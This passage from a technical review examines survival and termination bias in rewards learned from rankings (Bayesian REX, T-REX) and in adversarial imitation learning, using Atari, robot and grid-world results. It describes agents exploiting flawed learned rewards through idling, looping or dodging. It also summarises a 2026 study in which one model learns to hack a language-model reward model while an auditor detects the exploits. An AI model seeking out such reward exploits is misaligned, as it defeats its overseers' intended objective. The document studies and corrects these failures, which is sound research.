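### Where the 5th percentile gives no alarm

In Breakout, the player has to release the ball to start play, which a no-op policy never does. Brown and colleagues stopped the no-op episode at 7,000 steps. They also scored an agent trained on the single most probable reward, labeled "trained agent" here. The last two columns come from a second run, described below.

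| Breakout policy | Game score | Length | Predicted mean | 5th percentile | Mean, second run | 5th percentile, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 202.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 608.4 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 849.3 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 1,020.8 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained agent | 401.0 | 8,780.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
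| No-op | 0 | 7,000.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Again, the no-op policy has a higher predicted mean than any checkpoint. Its 5th percentile, 1.0, is below those of checkpoints B, C and D but above checkpoint A's 0.5, so even by this cautious estimate, an agent that never starts the game ranks above one that plays it badly.

The alarm is also weak because the idle run was short. The screen hardly changes while the game is idle, so both the mean and the 5th percentile should grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the no-op policy had run to the time-out at 99,994 steps, as in Beam Rider, its 5th percentile would have been about 14, higher than every checkpoint's. The test result therefore depends partly on when the idle run stops.

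The 5th percentile wrongly marks the best player as risky. The trained agent scores 401, but its 5th percentile is −370.2. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because the best demonstration scored only 32, so the ranking gave no evidence about hitting the upper rows of bricks. Choosing between these policies by the 5th percentile would favor the idle one over the only good one.

In Seaquest, the 5th percentile fails as a check because the no-op policy scores far above checkpoint D on it. The no-op policy has a predicted mean of 2,471.6 and a 5th percentile of 842.5, compared with 55.8 and 25.3 for checkpoint D. All four checkpoints and the no-op policy receive between 0.022 and 0.025 per step, and a constant reward of 0.024 per step would reproduce all five predicted means to within 7%. Nearly all the sampled rewards give idling a positive value, whereas in Beam Rider they disagree about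 it.

The Seaquest reward can't be only a constant, because agents trained on two rewards from this procedure scored 606 and 735, while the agent trained on +1 per step scored 1. Comparing five policies doesn't give enough detail to show what else the reward contains.

The no-op policy is informative only in games where idling prolongs the episode. In Space Invaders, an idle player dies after 504 steps, sooner than checkpoint A, and its predicted mean is 18.8, compared with 45.1 for A. A reward of +1 per step would also have ranked the no-op policy last.

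Enduro is a more useful test because the idle car lasted 3,322 steps, almost exactly as long as checkpoints A and B. The D-REX paper describes idling in Enduro as a way to prolong the game indefinitely, which doesn't match this result. The idle car's predicted mean was 245.9, compared with 324.7 for A. The reward therefore depends partly on driving, but the idle car still receives about three quarters as much as checkpoint A.

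### Adding the idle game to the ranking

Brown and colleagues then added two episodes to the 12 Breakout demonstrations, one from the trained agent ranked above the rest and one from the no-op policy ranked below the rest. When they sampled the weights again, the no-op policy's predicted mean fell from 41.2 to −5.0, and the trained agent's 5th percentile rose from −370.2 to 289.1. In Seaquest, adding a single 3,000-step stretch of idling at the bottom of the ranking lowered the prediction for the no-op policy from 2,471.6 to −321.7.

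The idle episode has so much influence because it is both the worst recording and among the longest. Suppose the reward were a constant 0.01 per step. A 600-step demonstration would have a return of 6, and the 7,000-step idle episode would have a return of 70. The Bradley–Terry model would then give the correct order a probability of about $e^{-64}$. Comparisons with the other short demonstrations would give similar results, so training would rule out a living bonus of that size.

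But the second Breakout test is not independent of the correction, because it scores the same policy that Brown and colleagues had just added to the ranking. A policy that moves the paddle back and forth without releasing the ball would be a fairer test, since the new reward might penalise only a motionless paddle. The correction also made the Seaquest predictions slightly worse. Checkpoint D has the highest game score of the four checkpoints, but after the correction its predicted mean was 3.2, below B's 3.7 and C's 3.8.

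### Comparisons at equal length

Bayesian REX looks much better when all trajectories are the same length. One of the researchers recorded four ways of playing Beam Rider, each for 1,000 steps, and four ways of playing Enduro, each for 3,325 steps.

| Game and behaviour | Game score | Predicted mean | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider: plays well | 1,092 | 12.4 | 5.8 |
| Beam Rider: plays badly | 396 | 10.7 | 4.5 |
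| Beam Rider: moves and shoots but tries to miss | 176 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Beam Rider: seeks enemy bullets, never shoots | 0 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Enduro: plays well | 177 | 246.7 | −113.2 |
| Enduro: passes cars, then lets them pass | 44 | 230.0 | −130.4 |
| Enduro: stays beside the last car | 0 | 190.8 | −160.6 |
| Enduro: rams other cars at speed | 0 | 148.4 | −214.3 |

Both the mean and the 5th percentile rank these behaviours sensibly. The player who shoots and deliberately misses is a good test, because this looks like competent play except for its result. The episodes are equally long, so a living bonus can't explain the ranking, and the sampled rewards must respond to what happens on the screen.

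An audit needs both this test and the no-op test. A reward can pass this one and still fail the other, because a constant reward per step cancels out between trajectories of equal length. In Beam Rider, the player who tries to miss receives 8.4 in 1,000 steps, and at that rate would exceed the good player's 12.4 after about 1,480 steps.

Brown and colleagues also compared 2,000-step segments of play by three Beam Rider agents. One of them, trained on an earlier version of the method, had learned to survive for a very long time by pressing left and right to keep its ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes. It scored 2.2 points in its 2,000 steps and got a predicted mean of 28.8, below the 36.7 for an agent trained on the true score. The order is correct, but about 550 more steps of dodging would have closed the gap.

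The third agent, trained on a Bayesian REX reward, scored 649 points in 2,000 steps, while the agent trained on the true score scored 2,135. Yet the third agent's predicted mean was 68.1. The pieces were equally long, so a constant living bonus can't explain this mistake.

### A reward that rises as the game goes on

The Space Invaders recordings varied in length, and Brown and colleagues found that length strongly affected the predictions. A player who hid behind a barrier and never fired had a higher predicted return than one who shot aliens in two of the columns. They therefore also scored just the first 600 steps of each recording. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures, assuming they used the same sampled rewards both times.

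| Behaviour | Game score | Full length | Predicted mean, full | Predicted mean, first 600 steps | Per step, first 600 | Per step, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 515 | 1,225 | 198.3 | 47.8 | 0.080 | 0.241 |
| Shoots only two columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 56.2 | 34.6 | 0.058 | 0.169 |
| Fires constantly, never dodges | 210 | 638 | 44.3 | 40.9 | 0.068 | 0.089 |
| Shoots its own shelters | 80 | 712 | 47.0 | 33.0 | 0.055 | 0.125 |
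| Hides, never shoots | 0 | 938 | 83.0 | 32.4 | 0.054 | 0.150 |
| Dodges, shoots to miss | 0 | 867 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 0.050 | 0.135 |
| Keeps moving, never shoots | 0 | 722 | 45.1 | 31.3 | 0.052 | 0.113 |

With equal lengths, the three behaviours that actually shoot at aliens come first. (The game scores are for the full recordings, so it is unclear whether the order among those three is right.)

The last two columns show that the three players who score nothing receive more reward per step later in the episode than at first. The rate for the player who hides, for example, rises from 0.054 to 0.150. Among these three, the longer the recording, the higher the later rate. A constant living bonus wouldn't produce this pattern. More likely, the reward responds to features that appear late in an episode whatever the player does, such as aliens that have moved down the screen. Comparing only the first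 600 steps limits the influence of such features but also hides the problem, because it leaves out most of the steps where they appear.

### A constraint on the worst demonstration

Before sampling, Brown and colleagues ruled out every reward under which the lowest-ranked demonstration has a negative return. They say that this helps the later training and that it shifts the range of the returns without affecting the comparisons, because the ranking model is invariant to affine transformations of the reward.

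That invariance holds only when episodes are equally long. These were not, so the constraint favours positive rewards per step. If the reward is the same at every step, the constraint allows any living bonus and rules out any living penalty. On the hill task, it would exclude the correct reward of −1 per step, because the worst episode has a return of −200. The constraint requires only that the average reward over the steps of the worst demonstration be non-negative, so an idle screen can still have a negative value, as it did after Brown and colleagues added the no-op recordings. Those recordings had negative returns even though they were then at the bottom of the ranking, so the constraint can't have applied to them.

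The survival bias also occurs without this constraint. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier version of the work, used a uniform prior, which treats all weights as equally likely. In Breakout, the no-op policy ran to the time-out and had a predicted mean of 6,256.2, compared with 21.5 for checkpoint D. Its 5th percentile was −134.9, so the alarm did work in that version. The two versions also differ in their features and how they scale the weights, so comparing them doesn't show how much the constraint contributes.

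### Passing the no-op test with a living penalty

In the 2020 paper, Brown and colleagues repeated the no-op test with two other ways of representing uncertainty. An *ensemble* consists of five T-REX networks trained from different random starts. *Dropout* randomly switches off some of a single network's connections during training, and keeps doing so afterwards to sample predictions. Each cell gives the predicted mean for checkpoint D, then for the no-op policy. For the ensemble, they subtracted checkpoint A's predicted return from every predicted return.

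| Game | Bayesian REX: D, no-op | Ensemble: D, no-op | Dropout: D, no-op |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6, 102.5 | 282.0, −1,000.0 | 63.5, 171.2 |
| Breakout | 13.9, 41.2 | −57.9, −39,338.4 | 56.0, 6,050.7 |
| Enduro | 526.2, 245.9 | 1,081.1, −1,618.1 | 663.3, 1,084.1 |
| Seaquest | 55.8, 2,471.6 | −386.3, −19,817.9 | 279.6, 16,211.1 |
| Space Invaders | 150.5, 18.8 | 443.3, −211.9 | 28.9, 8.4 |

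The ensemble ranks the no-op policy below checkpoint D in all five games. But in Seaquest it also ranks D below A, although D scores almost three times as many points and survives twice as long. In Breakout, an agent that scored 389 got a predicted return of −5,389.5, far below that of checkpoint A, which scored 1.8. In these two games, the ensemble seems to have learned something close to a living penalty, ranking the no-op policy last because it survives longest.

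This fits the earlier algebra. In these games, T-REX trains on snippets of equal length, which leave the per-step constant undetermined, so it could be negative as easily as positive. The dropout network trained on whole episodes in which better players lived longer, and its reward per step is positive. Detecting a living penalty requires the opposite test, with a policy that ends the episode as quickly as possible.

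The negative totals also show that Brown and colleagues audited the networks' raw outputs. T-REX normally passes these outputs through a sigmoid before training an agent, which makes the reward positive at every step. If the ensemble's agents were trained this way, the audited reward had a living penalty, but the agents received a living bonus. The agent trained on the ensemble's Seaquest reward scored 0. An audit should therefore use the reward in the form the agent will receive.

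The dropout result in Enduro has a different cause. The no-op policy and checkpoint A last equally long, but the predicted mean is 1,084.1 for the no-op policy and 541.7 for checkpoint A. This network gives a high value to frames that show a car falling behind.

### Why longer games looked better in Pong

T-REX learned a reward for Pong that favoured longer games without a clear result, which shows how a relationship between length and quality can reverse just beyond the demonstrations. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points. The average demonstration lost by nearly 16, so it lasted about 26 points, and the best lost by 6, so it lasted 36. Longer games were therefore usually better among the ranked demonstrations, but a 21–0 win lasts only 21 points.

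The number of points played rises until the players are almost level, then falls as the agent starts to win easily. An agent that tries to prolong the game should therefore end up near a draw, as T-REX's agent did. This explanation fits the result but is unconfirmed, because rallies also vary in length and Brown and colleagues didn't test it. They could have tested it by comparing the predicted returns of a quick 21–0 win and a long, narrow defeat.

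### Plots of predicted against true return

To check T-REX's rewards, Brown and colleagues plotted each trajectory's predicted return against its true return, including trajectories much better than any demonstration. If the two returns rise together, the reward seems to extrapolate correctly. They found accurate extrapolation in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and weaker correlations in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. So the plots did show a problem in Pong and Hero, where the agents did badly.

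A good plot of predictions against game score is weaker evidence, because an improving agent's trajectories get longer as they get better. Over checkpoints A to D in the Beam Rider table, game score has a correlation of 0.998 with the predicted mean and 0.997 with episode length, so a reward of +1 per step would give an equally convincing plot.

The robot plots are more informative because the checkpoints' trajectories all had 1,000 steps, so a constant reward would have produced a flat line. For Atari, plotting average reward per step against points per step would remove most of the effect of length. Adding an idle episode would be even simpler. In Beam Rider, the no-op policy would appear at the top left, with the highest predicted return and a score of zero.

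### Attention maps

The T-REX paper also includes *attention maps*, which show the parts of the image that influence the predicted reward. To make them, Brown and colleagues covered a small patch of the image with the background colour, measured how much the predicted reward changed, and repeated this across the whole image. In their view, the maps suggest that the networks learn relevant features.

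An attention map can't show a living bonus. If the reward is $c + g(s)$, the constant $c$ is the same with and without the patch, so it cancels out of the difference and the map is the same however large $c$ is. The maps also use the absolute size of the change, so they don't show whether an object raises or lowers the reward.

Features that look relevant to the task may be relevant only to survival. The highest-scoring Seaquest frame shows the submarine in a fairly safe area, and the lowest-scoring one shows an enemy about to hit it. In both, the network attends to the submarine and nearby enemies. These features matter to a player who wants points, but a reward for staying alive would need them too. In Pong, the network attends mainly to the ball and partly to the paddles, which looks ideal, yet the reward favoured long games. In Hero, the network attends to the character and the surrounding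 maze, but the agent scored nothing.

### Letting an agent search for the failure

A no-op policy tests only for a failure that someone has already thought of. Training an agent on the learned reward can reveal others, such as the dodging ship in Beam Rider. In the 2019 version of Bayesian REX, an agent trained on the average of the sampled rewards survived longer in Beam Rider than checkpoint D but played worse. It lasted 8,228 steps and scored 879, while D lasted 2,963 steps and scored 2,619. The agent's predicted mean was 97.4, compared with 20.7 for D. Its 5th percentile was also higher, at 61.2 compared with 9.6, so even the cautious estimate ranked the agent above D.

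In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) test whether an agent failed because of a bad reward or unsuccessful training. They train one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then score both with the learned reward. If the first agent performs badly but has the higher learned return, the learned reward is wrong.

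In Reacher, the robot-arm task, the learned reward correctly ordered 96.6% of unseen pairs. But the agent trained on it spun its arm and succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for the agent trained on the true reward. The learned reward gave the spinning agent 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. On HalfCheetah with the largest dataset, however, the learned reward gave the better agent the higher return, so the poor result came from the agent's training.

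Tien and colleagues attribute these failures to misleading features of the state, such as a slight correlation between high joint speed and high reward, rather than to episode length. Their results are still relevant to length because they show that accuracy on held-out pairs is weak evidence that a learned reward is right. Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so if better episodes are longer in both, a living bonus will order the held-out pairs correctly too.

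They also measured the distance between learned and true rewards with EPIC, a standard measure that needs no trained agent. On states from the reward's training data, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On states that the trained agents visited, they were further away (0.164 against 0.130). EPIC also can't detect a living bonus on any set of states, because it is based on the correlation between two rewards, and adding a constant to either one doesn't change that correlation.

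*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) automates the search for failures in reward models that score the responses of language models. One model, the Hacker, learns to find responses that exploit a fixed reward model, while another, the Auditor, learns to detect these exploits from the reward model's internal activity. During later training, the Auditor reduces the reward for suspicious responses. A similar search in a video game would probably find idling quickly if it maximised undiscounted return. Detecting idling from single frames could be harder, because an idle Beam Rider screen receives a reward of only 0.001, which becomes a problem only when repeated tens of thousands of times.

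## Survival and termination bias in adversarial imitation learning

Audits of rewards learned from rankings revealed living bonuses and penalties that nobody had chosen. In adversarial imitation learning, researchers choose the formula that determines the reward's sign, so they can turn the bias on or off and observe how the agent behaves.

An adversarial imitator learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a ranking. A discriminator estimates $D(s,a)$, the probability that a step with state $s$ and action $a$ came from the expert rather than the agent. Training alternates between the discriminator and the agent, whose reward is a function of $D$. If the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the best estimate is 0.5 everywhere.

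Three formulas for the reward are common. The numbers in this table use natural logarithms.

| Reward | $D = 0.1$ | $D = 0.5$ | $D = 0.9$ | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.105 | 0.693 | 2.303 | Always positive |
| Negative: $\log D$ | −2.303 | −0.693 | −0.105 | Always negative |
| Neutral: $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | −2.197 | 0 | 2.197 | Either |

All three rewards are higher for more expert-like steps. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, note that maximising such a reward also minimises a statistical distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's, provided that all episodes have the same length. When lengths vary, each extra step raises the agent's total under the positive reward and lowers it under the negative reward. The neutral reward can do either, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that it is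 mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent. At $D = 0.1$, the agent loses about 2.2 per step and can stop the loss by ending the episode.

### A loop that pays better than the goal

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a task that has three states, $s_1$, $s_2$ and a goal. The expert goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and then to the goal, where the episode ends. An agent could instead go from $s_1$ to $s_2$, back to $s_1$, to $s_2$ again and then to the goal.

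The move from $s_1$ to $s_2$ makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so a fully trained discriminator gives it $D = 0.5$. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so it gets $D = 2/3$. The expert never moves back, so that move gets $D = 0$, and the positive reward function gives it zero. Kostrikov and colleagues report the other two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, using base-10 logarithms; with natural logarithms they are 0.693 and 1.099. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same factor, so it can't change which route has the higher return.

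With a discount factor of 0.99, the two returns are

$$\text{direct: } 0.693 + 0.99 \times 1.099 = 1.78$$

$$\text{one loop: } 0.693 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.693 + 0.99^3 \times 1.099 = 2.44$$

The agent therefore does better by going round once before it finishes. The direct route would be better only if the reward for moving to $s_2$ were less than $(1-\gamma^2)/\gamma$ times the reward for reaching the goal. That factor is 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.99$, while the actual ratio of the rewards is 0.63. At that ratio, the direct route is better only if the discount factor is below about 0.73, far lower than researchers normally use.

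Looping forever gives an even higher return, about 34.8. Further training of the discriminator doesn't quickly fix this. Half of the looping agent's steps are still moves from $s_1$ to $s_2$, so $D$ for that move stays at 0.5. The reward for the final move rises because the agent never makes it, but it would have to reach about 34.5 to match endless looping. For that, the discriminator would have to be certain to within about one part in $10^{15}$ that the move was the expert's.

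The result doesn't depend on the task being small. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider an ideal discriminator that gives a reward $R$ for every expert action and 0 for every other. An agent can follow the expert until one step before the goal, then alternate indefinitely between a wrong action and a right one. However long the expert's path is, this gives at least as much return as finishing when the discount factor satisfies $\gamma \geq 1 - \gamma^2$, or about 0.618 and above. At 0.99, the return from the loop is about 50 times the return from the final step it replaces.

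### A reward for having finished

Both biases arise because the usual implementation stops adding rewards when an episode terminates, which amounts to giving the absorbing state a reward of zero. The agent therefore avoids termination when the reward is always positive and seeks it when the reward is always negative. The discriminator does not affect this zero reward, even if the demonstrations show clearly whether the expert wanted the episode to end.

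Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state, $r_{\text{abs}}$, as for any other state. The agent collects it at every step after termination. If the final step itself earns $r_{\text{last}}$, the return from that step becomes

$$r_{\text{last}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{abs}} + \cdots = r_{\text{last}} + \frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{abs}}}{1-\gamma}$$

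To implement this, they add one number to every state, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. When an episode terminates, they add a step into the absorbing state and a step from there to itself. They do this to both the expert's recordings and the agent's, so the discriminator can learn whether termination is typical of the expert.

In the three-state task, suppose the discriminator gives the absorbing state $D = 0.5$ and all other rewards stay the same. Each step after the goal then also earns 0.693. The direct route is now worth 69.7, one loop 69.0 and endless looping still 34.8, so the expert's route is best. On a task such as Hopper, the correction makes ending the episode less attractive instead. A good expert rarely falls, so the absorbing state appears almost only in the agent's recordings and gets a low $D$. At $D = 0.1$, the negative reward is −2.3 for every step after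 a fall, a discounted total of about −228, so the agent can no longer avoid negative rewards by falling.

Kostrikov and colleagues let the agent's value estimates build up this total gradually. They also tried using the closed form $\gamma\, r_{\text{abs}}/(1-\gamma)$ directly, but training was much less stable. This may be because, at a discount factor of 0.99, the formula multiplies every change in the discriminator's reward for the absorbing state by 99.

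The closed form works better when the rewards don't change. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo et al., 2023) studies imitation methods that learn action values directly, without a separate reward network. It shows that one such method, IQ-Learn, also treats a finished episode as worth zero. LS-IQ drives the reward towards a fixed maximum on the expert's steps and a fixed minimum on the agent's, so it can calculate the absorbing state's value as $r_A/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_A$ is the maximum for the expert's endings and the minimum for the agent's.

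With a minimum reward of −2 and a discount factor of 0.99, an ending in the agent's data has a value of −200. Under IQ-Learn's assumption, the agent would receive −2 for the final step and nothing afterwards, which is a higher return than it would get by carrying on badly. Al-Hafez and colleagues compare the two treatments of endings on a toy task in which a point has to reach a green area and any contact with a red area ends the episode. Only the agent with the corrected value reaches the green area consistently.

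### What the correction does for trained agents

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the survival bias on a simulated Kuka robot arm with three blocks on a table. One task was to reach a given block in as few frames as possible, and the other was to push one block next to another. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset steered the gripper to record 600 demonstrations. An agent trained with the positive reward and no reward for the absorbing state "completely fails" to imitate them, even with every frame of the demonstrations. Their full method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), learned the tasks quickly.

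This comparison is good evidence that a survival bias can ruin imitation of a task that ends in success, but weaker evidence that the absorbing state fixed the problem. The paper's listing of DAC uses the neutral reward. If the successful arm also used it, the comparison changed both the reward formula and the treatment of termination.

In a second comparison, Kostrikov and colleagues kept the reward formula fixed. They trained agents with the discriminator and neutral reward of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), introduced by Fu, Luo and Levine in 2017, with and without a learned reward for the absorbing state. From the learning curves, they conclude that the neutral reward also needs this correction where survival matters, because otherwise the agent may end episodes early to escape a penalty that arises only from the discriminator's early success.

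In a much larger test, Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. They varied dozens of design choices at random and compared the 95th percentile of scores under each choice. In five of the tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and a robot hand turning a pen), an episode ends early when the robot falls or drops the pen, so longer episodes are associated with better behaviour.

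On those five tasks, the positive reward did much better than the other formulas when the absorbing state was off, but this advantage disappeared when it was on. Orsini and colleagues conclude that without the absorbing state, much of the learning comes from the reward's bias rather than from imitating the expert. The results with an untrained discriminator on Hopper gave reason to suspect this, but here the discriminators were trained and the settings varied widely. With the absorbing state on, the neutral reward was best in every environment where the demonstrations came from a trained agent, and the negative reward was only slightly worse.

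The rewards ranked differently with human demonstrations. The positive reward did best on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. The people who recorded these demonstrations decided when they had finished, but the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the agent could not match the demonstrations' lengths. A living bonus can't explain the result, because episode length was fixed and every policy would receive the same amount of it. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the positive reward did well because the distance it minimises stays finite even when the agent can't copy some of the expert's behaviour.

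### Can a neutral formula do without the absorbing state?

Jena and colleagues argue that the neutral reward solves both problems by itself. If the ideal discriminator gives $R$ for an expert action and $-R$ for any other, each wrong action in a loop subtracts as much reward as the right one adds, and with discounting the loop always has a lower return than finishing. An agent that copies the expert and then ends the episode with a wrong action also gets a lower return than the expert, because it receives $-R$ for that action where the expert receives $R$.

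The proof compares the expert's path with paths that are nearly as good. An agent that can't yet produce expert actions gets $-R$ at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses $R$ if it ends the episode at once and about $63R$ if it continues for 100 steps. The termination bias early in training is therefore compatible with the proof.

The experiments use five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it first has to fetch a key and unlock a door. In both, only success ends the episode. Episodes in the other three can also end in failure. GoToDoor has four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only opening the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door before the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift, the agent has to pass lava on its way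 to the goal, and touching the lava ends the episode. The table gives success rates over 20 episodes from each of three training runs.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant penalty, $\log 0.5$ | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
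| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The positive reward failed almost completely, and the agents trained on it kept going until the time limit. The constant penalty, which uses no demonstrations, solved Empty perfectly. Success on Empty is therefore weak evidence of imitation, just as success on the standard pole task is weak evidence of reward learning. In RedBlueDoors the same penalty never succeeded, because the quickest way to end the episode is to open the blue door first, which fails the task.

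The neutral reward had the best results, but its lead over the negative reward is small. In GoToDoor the lead is two or three episodes out of 60, which could be due to chance with three training runs per reward. Its lead over DAC is much larger.

Jena and colleagues object that DAC's absorbing state requires changes to the environment, which may be impossible if the experimenter can only send actions to it. This seems a minor difficulty, because DAC adds its extra steps to recorded episodes and requires only a record of whether each one terminated. They also suspect that the absorbing state slows learning, since the agent has to match how often the expert terminates as well as everything else. DAC was indeed slower in their runs, but they ran it with PPO, while Kostrikov and colleagues designed it for an algorithm that reuses old experience.

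Their objection about wrong endings is more serious. DAC uses one absorbing state for every ending, so opening the wrong door leads to the same future reward as opening the right one. At a discount factor of 0.99, that future reward is worth 99 times the absorbing state's reward per step, and the difference between a right and a wrong final step may be too small to matter in comparison. DAC's success rate in GoToDoor is 0.26, about what an agent would get by opening one of the four doors at random. A separate absorbing state for each kind of ending might fix this, if the environment reports why an episode ended.

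Another study seems to contradict both papers. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight formulas on six simulated control tasks without correcting for termination. The table shows results for five of them, with PPO agents and five expert trajectories, on a scale where the expert scores about 1.

| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
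|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, $-\log(1-D)$ | 1.101 | 0.966 | 1.007 | 1.069 | 1.101 | 0.913 |
| $D$ itself | 1.106 | 0.895 | 1.007 | 1.080 | 1.099 | 0.924 |
| $e^D$ | −0.008 | 0.698 | 0.562 | 0.243 | 1.107 | 0.913 |
| Neutral | 0.014 | 0.324 | −0.004 | −0.001 | 1.105 | 0.912 |
| Negative, $\log D$ | 0.014 | 0.020 | −0.004 | −0.001 | 1.104 | 0.887 |

Wang and Li conclude that the positive reward is good enough for typical control tasks and that survival bias may be less widespread than people think. They say their results conflict with those of Kostrikov and colleagues.

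The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Episodes in HalfCheetah and Reacher have a fixed length, so all the formulas work there, as the algebra predicts. In the other four tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a living bonus encourages the agent to stay up, which helps with the task. BipedalWalker also ends when the robot reaches the far end of its course, so a survival bias could in principle make the robot delay finishing, although the positive reward still scored 0.966. None of the other five tasks ends in success, so a survival bias had little chance to do harm in these experiments. Jena and colleagues had no task in which the agent only has to stay up.

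The neutral reward's failures on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d fit Kostrikov and colleagues' account of its early negative values. Its scores on these three tasks equal those of the negative reward to three decimal places, so both rewards may well have taught the robots to fall immediately. The zero at termination is a more likely cause than the formula, since the neutral reward did best on comparable tasks when Orsini and colleagues switched the absorbing state on. The learning algorithm also matters, since on BipedalWalker the neutral reward failed with PPO but did very well with TD3, which learns from stored experience.

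The row for $e^D$ shows that making the reward positive isn't enough. This reward ranges from 1 to 2.72, so a robot still collects 37% of the maximum even if the discriminator rejects every step. Under $D$ itself, it would collect almost nothing. Wang and Li suspect that such a high minimum harms early learning. On these tasks, a living bonus seems to help only when it is small enough not to obscure the differences in reward between steps.

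### Termination in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still adjust the reward to the task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) warns that in robot manipulation tasks that end on success, positive rewards would lead agents to stay alive and never finish. It describes subtracting the largest possible reward to make every step's reward negative. This relies on knowing that ending is good, and it could fail if a robot can also end an episode by breaking something, as the wrong doors in the grid worlds show.

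*Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a discriminator reward between 0 and 1 for legged robots, so this reward can never penalise a step. A separate task reward penalises unwanted movements such as drifting sideways.

Driving simulation needs a living bonus for a different reason. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) observes that the discriminator usually classifies steps correctly, which makes the average reward negative, and that earlier work added a constant of 5 to compensate. With the neutral reward, this constant would keep a step's reward positive until $D$ fell below about 0.7%. But a stronger discriminator gives lower rewards, so the agent's incentive to avoid a crash depends on how well the discriminator is doing. The paper keeps the living bonus but steadies it by replacing the constant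 with an offset that adapts to the discriminator and encourages survival most when the discriminator is confident that the steps are the agent's.

Like DAC, other work changes the value assigned to the end of an episode. In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) train a drone to fly fast between obstacles, and an episode ends when the drone reaches the goal or crashes. They began with LS-IQ and absorbing-state rewards of +2 and −2, but training was unstable because the agent received high rewards at terminal states even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle. They then lowered the +2 to 0 and calculated the absorbing state's value directly.

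With the goal 60 metres away, the original LS-IQ drone flew an average of 40.4 metres in the sparsest forest and 19.4 in the densest. The RAPID drone averaged 64.1 and 40.2 metres. (A drone that swerves can cover more than 60 metres.) The two systems had the same network and settings except for their treatment of absorbing states, so the change in treatment made a large difference. But Kim, Bae and colleagues changed both the rewards and the method of calculation, and the averages don't separate the effects of these two changes.

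Termination can distort learning even when its explicit reward is zero. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert presses an emergency stop when a robot's policy goes wrong. When the stop counted as termination, the policy learned to avoid stops even with the reward for interventions set to zero everywhere, and its success rate collapsed. Ending the episode removed all the reward the robot could still have earned, and this loss outweighed the other terms. The paper instead treats the stop as a truncation, so the value of the next state still counts.

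Leaving termination out of the calculation causes the opposite error. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn, without demonstrations, which actions tend to lead to a given goal. Suppose a risky action ends in failure nine times out of ten but otherwise always reaches the goal, while a safe action never ends in failure and reaches the goal half the time. A learner that counts only the attempts that survive prefers the risky action, even though it reaches the goal in 10% of all attempts and the safe action does so in 50%. The paper corrects this by weighting the estimates by the probability of survival and adding the logarithm of that probability when training the policy. Its agents survived more often and reached more goals. The correction doesn't yet fully handle time limits, because it's unknown whether an attempt that was cut off would have failed later.

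Researchers have also started to search for reward formulas automatically. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to propose new functions of the discriminator's output and evaluates them by the agent's performance. If most of the test tasks reward survival, such a search could favour a formula because of its sign, as a person comparing the rows for Hopper might.

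### Where the bias comes from

In adversarial imitation learning, the bias comes from the reward's formula and the zero reward assigned at termination. Both are visible in the code, so someone who knows whether success or failure ends an episode can predict before training which formula will do harm. The experiments mostly confirm these predictions.

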